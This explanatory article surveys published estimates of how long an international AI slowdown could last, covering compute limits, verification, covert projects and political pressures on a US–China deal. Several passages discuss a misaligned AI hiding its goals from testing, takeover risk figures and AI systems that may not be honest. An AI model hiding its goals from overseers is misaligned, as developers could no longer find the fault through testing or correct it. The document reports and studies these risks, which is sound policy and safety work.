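# How many years could an international AI slowdown last?

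## What does it mean for an AI slowdown to last a number of years?

An international AI slowdown is an agreement among governments to make frontier AI, the most capable AI at a given time, advance more slowly than it otherwise would. A slowdown that stops the development of more capable AI altogether is a halt, and a halt that its parties intend to be temporary is a pause.

No international AI slowdown is in force as of December 2026. Researchers and policy groups have estimated, mostly since 2024, how long one could last, and their estimates range from months to several decades. The estimates differ partly because these groups disagree about politics and technology, and partly because they use years to measure different things.

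Nearly all of these proposals aim to delay superintelligence, which means AI that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task.

### Why anyone wants more time

The main reason is safety. A modern AI system gets its behaviour from an automated training process, not from rules that engineers write line by line. The process adjusts billions of numbers (the model's weights) until the system performs well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers why the system makes a particular choice. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, conclude that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, before they build superintelligence. They think a misaligned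 superintelligence would plausibly lead to human extinction. Two of the same team, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would keep a halt in place until the field has justified confidence that it can proceed safely, which they say could take decades of research.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose team at the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios about AI, explained in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) why a slowdown of a few months would probably not be enough. A very capable system with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it, so developers cannot count on finding the fault through testing and fixing it. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Safe methods may also be slower or need more computing power, which would add to the delay.

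A short pause might suffice if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues grant that this might work if companies acted with far more caution than they do today, but they would not rely on it. Early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and systems that could solve it may be too dangerous to build before it is solved. Much of the disagreement over how many years to ask for is about whether to rely on AI systems for this research.

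Other advocates want the time as much for society as for the laboratories. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that voters and legislatures need time to decide how to share the benefits of AI, and that states need time to prepare for new military technology. However, Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that a long delay would also postpone any help AI could give against nuclear war or engineered pandemics. The post estimates that this consideration allows a delay of decades but not centuries.

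### What an agreement would limit

Developers improve AI models by using more compute and better methods, and an agreement can limit either. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Because chips vary in computing power, analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

The MIRI draft starts with limits on compute. It bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, must keep them in a monitored facility. Companies had already exceeded the 10^24 limit when the draft was written. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

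A fixed limit on compute weakens over time because better algorithms reach the same AI capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate at which the compute needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model trained at the legal limit three years after signing would have required 27 times as much compute on the day of signing. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of progress. Their draft agreement therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, a step they describe as controversial and normally a bad idea.

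Governments could instead cap what permitted models can do. In the plan that Astral Codex Ten describes, companies keep training new models under a capability ceiling, which the United States and China raise at the same rate. AI Frontiers suggests narrower rules, which inspectors inside the companies would enforce. Some would restrict AI systems that do AI research on their own, and others would restrict post-training, the later stage of training that builds skills such as coding. A capability cap directly targets what people fear, but it requires someone to judge how dangerous a model will be, and as MIRI notes, nobody has a reliable method for predicting when a model will acquire a dangerous capability.

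Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, could undermine any of these limits. If each generation of systems designs a better one, years of progress might take only months. Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation of this work is the end of 2028, while the independent experts whom Scher and colleagues cite give medians between 2028 and 2033. The date affects any estimate of how long a slowdown could last, because an agreement that begins after automation has to hold back a much faster process than one that begins before it.

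### Why a few countries and chip makers matter

Limits on compute are practical only because so few companies make the chips. Only a few firms design advanced AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can produce them, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. According to Astral Codex Ten, all of these firms are in the United States, China or places that one of the two greatly influences. The same two countries host most frontier development. If they agreed, they could control who receives new chips and would have considerable leverage over everyone else.

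Verification, how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement, builds on this concentration. AI Frontiers proposes that governments obtain production and sales records from the leading chip producers and compare the totals with the compute that known projects declare. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check. These comparisons are meant to catch covert projects that develop advanced AI in violation of the agreement. The method works less well the longer governments wait to start counting, because more chips will have spread to more places.

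### Four meanings of "how long"

A hypothetical example shows how much the possible answers can differ. Suppose that without a treaty, some company would build superintelligence at the start of 2031. On 1 January 2030, a ten-year treaty between the major powers takes effect and halts frontier development, and everyone complies for five years. In January 2035, one party starts a covert project. The remaining work would have taken the leading companies one year at full speed, but the covert project has far fewer chips and takes three, finishing at the start of 2038. The other parties never find out, and the treaty stays formally in force until it expires at the end of 2039.

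In legal terms, this slowdown lasted ten years, but it delayed superintelligence by seven, from 2031 to 2038. Five of those seven years came from compliance, and the other two were extra time the covert project needed because it was short of chips.

Suppose that in 2029 the leading country was nine months ahead of its nearest rival. Without a treaty, it could have spent only about nine months on caution before the rival overtook it. Suppose also that safety researchers lost the treaty's first two years to setting up laboratories and getting permission to experiment on large models, which left them six years of useful work before superintelligence arrived. The same hypothetical history can then be described by four different figures: ten years, seven years, nine months and six years.

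**Time in force** runs from the start of an agreement to its expiry or its breakdown, which may come through withdrawal, open violation or collapse. The risk of breakdown can be expressed as an annual breakdown rate, the chance that an agreement still in force fails during the next year. Time in force is the easiest of the four quantities to compare with past treaties, but it can make an agreement look more effective than it was. The invented treaty was in force for ten years, but the last five were years of impairment, when an agreement still exists on paper but no longer restrains AI development much.

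**Delay to superintelligence.** Measuring this delay requires estimating when superintelligence would have arrived without the slowdown. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, a delay of ten years. If it would otherwise have arrived in 2033, the same agreement and the same arrival in 2040 would count as a delay of seven years. The delay can also be shorter than the time the agreement is in force, even if nobody cheats. If factories keep making chips during a slowdown, they create a compute overhang, computing power that would make progress faster if the slowdown ended. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that developers who went back to racing might have ten or even a hundred times the compute they would otherwise have had. They would then make the remaining progress faster, which would cancel part of the delay.

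A **lead** is how far one developer or country is ahead of another, in months or years of progress, and it matters most where no international agreement exists. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, assumes a lead of two to nine months for a leading company, or one to three years if the US government steps in to secure it. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes one to twelve months for a leading company. These numbers are small because they measure a gap between competitors. A treaty is supposed to make competitors slow down together, so that nobody has to use up a lead to be careful. A person who expects a six-month lead may therefore agree with someone who expects a treaty to hold for ten years.

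**Safety work.** For those who want a slowdown mainly for safety, the other three quantities matter because they affect how much safety work gets done, and calendar years are a poor measure of that. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade of research by humans alone would be enough to solve alignment. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a huge number of AI researchers that were as able as human ones and a hundred times faster. A short slowdown that permits such systems could therefore allow more safety work than a long one that forbids them. This depends on the systems themselves being honest and aligned, which is in doubt.

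### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but their agreements so far are modest. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House named this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name can mislead, because the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In official American usage, the phrase therefore now covers ordinary AI too.

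Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said both sides favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. On the same day, Trump spoke against strong regulation of AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These agreements do not limit compute, research or the capability of models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

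The published durations are conditional on an agreement that nobody has signed. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist. The AI Futures Project presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance of that plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. The expected delay depends heavily on the chance of signing. If an agreement would delay superintelligence by ten years, and governments have a 10 percent chance of signing it, the expected delay from that agreement is one year.

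## What estimates have been published, and what does each one count?

The shortest published estimates are a few months. They measure how far the leader is ahead of its competitors, so they do not depend on governments signing an agreement. The longest estimates are several decades and assume that nearly every government cooperates.

### A few months: using up a lead

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has an ending in which the leading company slows down. By October 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI system that makes its research 70 times faster, but fears are growing that the system is misaligned. The committee that oversees the company votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain goes back to a design whose reasoning people can read, and the replacement makes research only 20 times faster. By December a Chinese rival has caught up.

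In the slowdown ending of the scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain spends about four months below its earlier research speed. It recovers by February 2028, when its newest system speeds up research 200 times. The recovery is possible because the US president makes five other American companies sell OpenBrain most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. American and Chinese diplomats discuss slowing down together in December 2027, but they don't reach an agreement.

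These dates are a conditional forecast. The authors tried to predict accurately and don't recommend either of their two endings. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely leave humans in control from that point on, not what was most likely to happen.

In October 2025, Greenblatt described five plans, A to E, in order of declining political will, and considered what safety work each would allow. He assumes that in Plan C the leading company spends two to nine months on preventing misalignment, then hands further research over to AI systems, perhaps crudely. Plan D relies on a small team inside the company with limited compute, and under Plan E almost nobody makes an effort on safety.

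The alignment roadmap for AI 2040, which Greenblatt wrote with Thomas Larsen, would save part of such a lead for later, so that the AI systems that take over the research also have time to be careful. The pause itself would therefore be shorter than the lead.

In his July 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that a government determined to stay ahead of China can accept only safety rules that delay it by a few months. The six months that Scher and colleagues expect from an American pause are also limited by the lead over China.

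### One to three years: one government, or only two

In Greenblatt's Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, and developers use the time for safety work. The plan needs more political will than Plan C but no agreement with China.

Scher and colleagues give a similar figure for a different case, in which the United States and China agree to stop but do not enforce the halt elsewhere. They expect the next closest developer to catch up "likely in a couple of years". This covers only the time needed to reach today's frontier, and they say it is unclear how long the developer would then take to reach superintelligence. The delay to superintelligence could therefore be much longer.

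### Ten years: the timetable of AI 2040

Greenblatt's Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and a ten-year period with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff. Takeoff is the stage in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Nine months later, he and five others co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project scenario, which describes such a decade year by year. Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

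Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers, sets out the scenario's timetable as it stood in October 2026:

- **2029.** The US president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training runs stop, although companies may keep running the models they have. By the end of the year most countries have joined.
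- **2030.** Research and training restart under common rules. Developers must slow down whenever safety requires it and make nearly all AI research public. The rules also aim to let more companies and countries catch up, and to keep progress reversible.
- **2030 to 2035.** AI improves at a controlled pace, up to the level of the best human experts.
- **2035.** AI equals or surpasses top experts in every field, and the parties stop making it more capable.
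- **2035 to 2040.** Researchers, with a very large number of these AI systems helping them, work on alignment.
- **2040.** Regulators gradually loosen the limits, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins.

Kokotajlo's account in the 80,000 Hours interview matches this outline, including the complete halt in the mid-2030s.

The headline figure of ten years is the delay to superintelligence, from 2030 to 2040. On the same timetable, the agreement restrains AI for about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. AI at the level of top experts arrives only about five years late, since Kokotajlo says developers would otherwise have reached that level in 2030. The period the authors call a slowdown includes two halts, one of up to a year at the start and one of five years from 2035. AI keeps getting more capable during the five years between them.

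Both the start and end of the ten years are uncertain. The 2030 start reflects Larsen's estimate, when work on the scenario began, of a roughly even chance that AI research would be fully automated by then. Kokotajlo expects somewhat faster progress. Plan A also allows the second halt to continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to the scenario, says superintelligence follows so soon after 2040 only "for narrative flow". If the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that long. His own summary allows about ten years for research at the top-expert level, until the mid-2040s, while the scenario allows five.

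### The alternatives in AI 2040

The scenario's six authors compare Plan A with other choices the United States could make in 2029. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimated how long takeoff would last under most of these choices, counting from the first AI that can automate coding to the first AI capable of taking over from humans. His figures, which Hamamoto reports, are medians over the different ways of carrying out each plan, assuming the attempt begins in early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds that five of the authors put on each plan happening.

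| Plan | What happens | Length of takeoff | Authors' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Companies race at close to full speed | About 1 year | 25–50% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 10–20% |
| C+ | The United States buys time with domestic regulation and measures such as export controls | About 1.5 years | 8–25% |
| B | The United States sabotages Chinese AI development and spends the larger lead on safety | About 2 years with cyberattacks only, 3 with physical attacks | 8–15% |
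| A | The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown | About 6 years | 3–15% |
| S | Governments halt frontier progress for at least a few years | No estimate | No separate figure |

The odds for Plan A are a little lower than the 5 to 20 percent that 80,000 Hours reports, possibly because the AI Futures Project keeps revising its documents. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D.

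Takeoff lasts about a year even when everyone races, so slowing down gains only the time beyond that year. On Lifland's medians, a company that uses up part of its lead gains about a month, though the figures are so rounded that the gain could be nothing or two months. Domestic regulation gains about six months, sabotage one or two years, and a verified agreement about five years.

Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2040, gives a median of five years, half the ten-year delay in its scenario. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an AI might be capable of taking over before it counts as a superintelligence, and because the median covers less successful versions of the plan as well as the one in the scenario. Even so, Lifland expects a typical attempt to stretch takeoff by considerably less than ten years.

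Lifland and Greenblatt also differ on how much safety the time would provide. Lifland puts the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 28 percent under Plan A, against 75 percent in a race. Greenblatt had put the risk of takeover under his own ten-year plan at 7 percent.

### A decade or two: a deadline

In a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says governments should plan to finish what they want to do with an agreement within "a decade or two". He thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. The American–Russian nuclear arms treaties START and New START held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

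Alexander adds two technical limits. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors might miss would need somewhat more than a decade to become dangerous. Better chips and algorithms might also, within a few decades, let people train dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide. If the calculation about covert projects is right, the second of Alexander's two decades is much riskier than the first, and it is safe only if nobody is running such a project or if the project goes badly.

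Alexander is therefore setting a deadline, not predicting that an agreement would survive for ten or twenty years. One of his examples fell far short of that. The deadline applies only while humans are still in charge of keeping the deal. In the scenario, governments give AI systems they have come to trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and Alexander thinks waiting is much less dangerous after that.

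### Several decades: a halt until superintelligence is safe

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement that would postpone superintelligence until "proper mitigation efforts" are in place, which they say could take decades. This is their guess at how long those efforts might take, not a forecast of how long the agreement would hold. They believe the measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but warn that advances in AI could make them less effective.

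Scher and colleagues also want the halt to start at a lower level of capability than the one in AI 2040, before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. Human researchers would then do most of the alignment work, which explains part of the difference between ten years and several decades.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a policy plan by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, proposes a first phase in which countries would adopt laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. This is a fixed target, not a prediction of how long governments would keep to the plan.

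Some people involved in AI 2040 would also prefer a longer delay. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario, a staff member of Lightcone, which helped produce it, favoured either a version of Plan S meant to gain more than 25 years or strict limits on chip supply. The staff member thought the chip limits would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the scenario's authors replied that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

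### How much of the spread is disagreement?

Much of the variation in published estimates comes from different assumptions about how many governments cooperate and how much they are willing to give up. Greenblatt's estimates range from two months to ten years, Lifland's from one year to six, and those of Scher and colleagues, within a single paper, from six months to decades. None of them changes their view of AI between the low figure and the high one.

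The comparison is fairer among the estimates that assume strong international cooperation. Greenblatt and AI 2040 give ten years, Alexander gives ten to twenty, *A Narrow Path* gives twenty, and Scher and colleagues describe an open-ended halt. The remaining gap reflects real disagreements, mainly about whether to rely on AI systems for alignment research and how long governments would keep their word. Kokotajlo's main objection to an indefinite halt is that it would probably break down at some point, and progress would then go ahead at full speed. He told Rodriguez that he might change his mind if a halt turned out to be politically easier and more stable than Plan A.

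These figures also represent fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. Larsen, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander, and the same four wrote *AI 2040* with Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead. Greenblatt, *AI 2040* and Alexander all give about a decade, but those estimates come from collaborators who have read and edited one another's work. Scher and Barnett co-wrote both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's papers. The estimates come from perhaps three groups, and all three want governments to slow AI down.

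The table below lists the main estimates from shortest to longest.

| Length | Source and date | What it counts | Kind of figure | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 months | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Time the leading company spends below its earlier research speed | Scenario dates, as a conditional forecast | The company votes to slow down and the US government gives it more compute |
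| 2–9 months | Greenblatt, Plan C, October 2025 | Lead of one company | Assumption | The company is willing to spend its lead on safety |
| About 6 months | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | US lead over the nearest Chinese company | Forecast | The United States pauses alone |
| 1–3 years | Greenblatt, Plan B, October 2025 | Lead | Assumption | The US government secures the lead |
| A couple of years | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Time until the next developer reaches the frontier | Forecast | The United States and China stop, without global enforcement |
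| About 6 years, or 5 more than in a race | Lifland, as Hamamoto reports, 2026 | Length of takeoff | Forecast | Governments attempt a verified slowdown from early 2029 |
| 10 years | Greenblatt, Plan A, October 2025 | Time for safety work during a slow takeoff | Assumption | Strong international cooperation |
| 10 years | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Delay to superintelligence, from 2030 to 2040 | Scenario dates, within a recommendation | The United States and China make a deal in 2029 |
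| 10–20 years | Astral Codex Ten, July 2026 | Time in which to finish using an agreement | Deadline | The United States and China make a deal |
| 15–30 years | Commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion, 2026 | Time gained | Forecast | Governments heavily restrict the supply of chips |
| 20 years | *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Time without superintelligence | Target | Countries adopt the plan's laws and institutions |
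| More than 25 years | A version of Plan S in the AI Futures Project discussion, 2026 | Time gained | Target | Governments halt frontier development |
| Potentially decades | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Length of a halt | Target that depends on safety, with no fixed date | A US–China coalition enforces the halt worldwide |

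## What would push governments and companies to abandon a slowdown?

Governments would have to keep choosing a slowdown every year after signing an agreement. Some pressures to abandon it would be strongest at the start, when investors take their losses. Others, including the temptation to seek a military advantage, would probably grow.

### Investment and share prices

AI companies have promised to spend large sums that will pay off only if demand for AI keeps growing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they bring in.

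A serious slowdown would lower the profits that investors expect, so share prices could fall on the day governments announced it. Thorbecke (2026) warns in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a sharp change in sentiment "would devastate markets" because the world economy is so exposed to the AI boom. She uses this to argue for safety, since an AI catastrophe could also cause a crash. But if a slowdown treaty caused the crash, the president would face pressure to withdraw from it.

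How much companies would lose depends on what the agreement limits. If they can keep running and selling the models they have, as in the first year of *AI 2040*, their data centres still earn money. A ban on making new chips would do far more damage to Nvidia and its suppliers. Plan A's rule that nearly all AI research must be public would also make it harder for any company to stay ahead. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan, complains that it treats this forced sharing as having little effect on profits. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects much of his account.

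Most of this pressure would come early. Investors would take their main loss once, and the chips companies owned when the agreement was signed would be out of date within a few years. But the pressure would continue if AI kept improving during the slowdown, because the industry would keep growing and would still have the money and motive to lobby for looser rules.

### Medicine and growth

The benefits lost to a slowdown add up more gradually. Every year of delay is a year without treatments that more capable AI might have found, and patients' families would have good reason to complain. The loss would be largest under a halt like MIRI's, which stops development before AI can automate research. Alexander argues in his Astral Codex Ten post that the loss would be much smaller under Plan A, because AI at the level of top experts would be available from the mid-2030s. He writes that if the investor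 Marc Andreessen hopes for a cancer cure by 2050, Plan A would deliver one by 2035.

Whether people accept the drawbacks of a slowdown depends on whether they believe in the danger. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the loudest objection to the plan is the belief that superintelligence is not coming soon. He thinks this belief is wrong, but agrees that anyone who holds it should oppose the plan. By the same reasoning, voters who accepted a slowdown would have reason to oppose it if they later came to doubt the danger.

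### Military advantage

On 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, praised the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. He also said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. A rule about who approves an attack does not slow research, so it is compatible with keeping a lead, but a slowdown would be harder to reconcile with that goal.

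The reward for breaking an agreement would probably increase over time. As permitted AI came closer to superintelligence, a country that broke away would have less work left to do, and a compute overhang would let it work faster. Economic growth could also upset the military balance. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows 150 percent a year while China's grows 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start. In the scenario, governments therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. The zones would reduce this danger, but they would also extend the agreement from AI to much of industry and give the parties more to quarrel about.

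Plan A's main deterrent is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country puts data centres where the other could destroy them, so a country that broke the deal would lose the computers it needed to benefit from breaking it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this could make a crisis worse. Nuclear forces deter partly because enough would survive a first strike to hit back, but exposed data centres would not survive one, which could tempt a frightened government to act first.

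A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, adds that dangerous AI progress gives no signal as clear as a nuclear missile launch on radar, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. A country could also use the threat for other purposes. For instance, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from destroying both countries' compute. Mutual vulnerability would probably discourage a planned withdrawal, but it might make a sudden breakdown more likely.

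### New leaders and fading fear

A deal lasting from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Friedman notes that formal treaties need the Senate's consent, Congress controls spending, and private companies that own laboratories and data centres could go to court. A president in a hurry might rely on executive power instead, but a successor could undo such a deal more easily. Friedman would start with narrower obligations, written into domestic law that could survive a change of leader. China might also change leaders, since Xi Jinping will turn 87 in 2040.

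Policy can change quickly even under the same leader. In 2025 Trump raised tariffs on China to as much as 140 percent, then praised Xi and agreed to a one-year trade truce by the end of October. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* describes this reversal and predicts that both countries will use the calm to become less dependent on each other. The United States wants its own supply of rare earth minerals, and China wants its own advanced chips. The calm lasts partly because each can hurt the other, so whichever country becomes self-sufficient first will have less to fear from ending it. A slowdown that depended on the same mutual restraint would weaken in the same way.

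Fear of AI may also fade. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the push for new talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5. This shows that a government can lift an emergency restriction within weeks, but it is weak evidence of how long a treaty would last, because these were narrow export controls on particular models.

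In *AI 2040*, several more shocks like Mythos persuade the US government to seek a deal. If the deal worked, there would be fewer shocks, and people might conclude that the danger had never been real. The pressure to abandon the deal would therefore grow as it succeeded, and would be hard to counter because nobody can show voters the disaster that an agreement prevented.

### A bargain that both governments would accept

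The United States and China may both fear an AI disaster and still disagree about which of them should be ahead after a slowdown. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks these concessions would make the deal attractive in Beijing and probably unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would probably be unacceptable in Beijing, which would see it as containment.

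A simple example shows how much support for a deal depends on fear of losing control of AI. Suppose each of two governments wants as much influence as possible in a future where humans still control AI, and each expects to win 70 percent of that influence in a race. These expectations add up to more than 100 percent because both sides are optimistic. Suppose also that both put the risk of losing control at 50 percent in a race and 10 percent under a deal. Each government's expected share of influence is then 35 percent in a race (50 percent of 70 percent) and 45 percent under a deal that splits influence equally (90 percent of 50 percent), so both should sign.

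If both governments instead put the risk of takeover at 10 percent in a race and 5 percent under a deal, the race is worth 63 points to each. They would need 126 points between them to prefer a deal, but a deal offers only 95, so no division would satisfy both. On Lifland's estimates of takeover risk, 75 percent in a race and 28 percent under Plan A, many divisions would. But both governments would have to believe numbers close to his and keep believing them. A deal that both considered fair when they signed could become unacceptable as their fear faded, even if neither had broken its rules.

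Chinese officials have their own reasons for suspicion. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. In July, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Most Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download and modify them, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to react the same way if American negotiators press it to restrict such models.

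*AI 2040* expects China to want a deal because it is behind. If superintelligence gives the leading country a decisive advantage, an enforced tie is better for China than losing. However, Chinese leaders may not see their position that way. The critical essay notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and many other fields, and doubts that a confident rising power would accept such an invasive deal because it is only months behind in AI. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control, because an international body with access to their research might limit their military and weaken the Communist Party's authority.

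One of the scenario's authors at the AI Futures Project accepted part of this objection, agreeing that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The author added that the United States would then have more reason to sign, because the country that is falling behind usually wants a deal more. But Plan A deliberately helps China catch up. If it worked, it would gradually remove the reason its authors give for China to join, and China would need a different reason to stay, such as a share of the profits or fear of losing control of AI.

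### Who decides what the rules allow?

Even parties committed to a slowdown would disagree about new methods. *AI 2040* describes a hypothetical dispute in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job after release. Chinese regulators think the method is safe. American regulators want to ban it, because they approve models by testing them before release, and a model that keeps learning could acquire dangerous abilities afterwards. The US president calls Xi, they bargain and threaten each other, and eventually Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

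The critical essay's main objection is that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling such disputes. The plan would ban a method when most countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The essay contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is meant to produce different results than power alone would. Without a similar system, China and the United States would have few options between an angry phone call and destroying each other's data centres. The essay argues that they would hesitate to sign on those terms, and that they would probably fail to agree on a procedure, since they might deadlock if they decided alone and neither would want other countries to cast the deciding vote.

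In reply, the AI Futures Project author said the team had debated how much structure to include and might work on more later. The author argued that public research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose, and invited critics to suggest something better. This is a reasonable answer to someone who prefers no deal, but it gives less support to the claim that the deal would last ten years, because every important advance could start another dispute like the one in 2031. A fixed limit on compute would cause fewer such disputes, but governments would still have to decide when to change it.

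### What could hold a slowdown together

Job losses and frightening incidents could strengthen support for a slowdown as well as weaken it. In September 2026 Thorbecke described a cyberattack involving an OpenAI agent as the latest warning, and said it had attracted attention in both the United States and China. Safety has also become a larger concern among Chinese researchers. She cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese developers' practices lag behind this research, since only five of ten leading developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

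Voters hostile to AI might abandon Plan A for something stricter, because under the plan enormous numbers of AI systems take over much of the economy. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, an online discussion, one participant called the plan's handover of power to AI "indescribably abhorrent" and argued that political momentum favoured a full halt.

*AI 2040* expresses the hope that rapid growth would win such people over. In the scenario, AI at the level of top experts can soon do most white-collar jobs, and the economy grows so quickly that the US government can afford to pay everyone a "citizen's dividend". Astral Codex Ten puts the payment at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. According to a footnote that a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during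 the 2030s, which works out at roughly 70 percent a year. Other countries would also receive a share of the new wealth, so ending the deal would put many people's incomes at risk.

This is also why *AI 2040* favours Plan A over a complete halt, which it expects to be unstable. Mowshowitz summarises its answer as the need to keep AI moving forward and to pay people "a dividend of sorts". Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", but that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* also treats the dividend as essential. He expects the deal to fail politically if a few companies keep the gains while everyone else loses work.

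The argument doesn't cover about the first four years of the agreement. Governments sign in 2029, but the payments begin in 2033, so fear would have to sustain the agreement until then. Those are also the years when investors would be angriest and enforcement would be weakest. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, notes that AI systems could do little to enforce the deal at the beginning and much more later. In the scenario, reliable lie detection eventually makes cheating very difficult. If this is right, an agreement that survived its first few years would become more stable.

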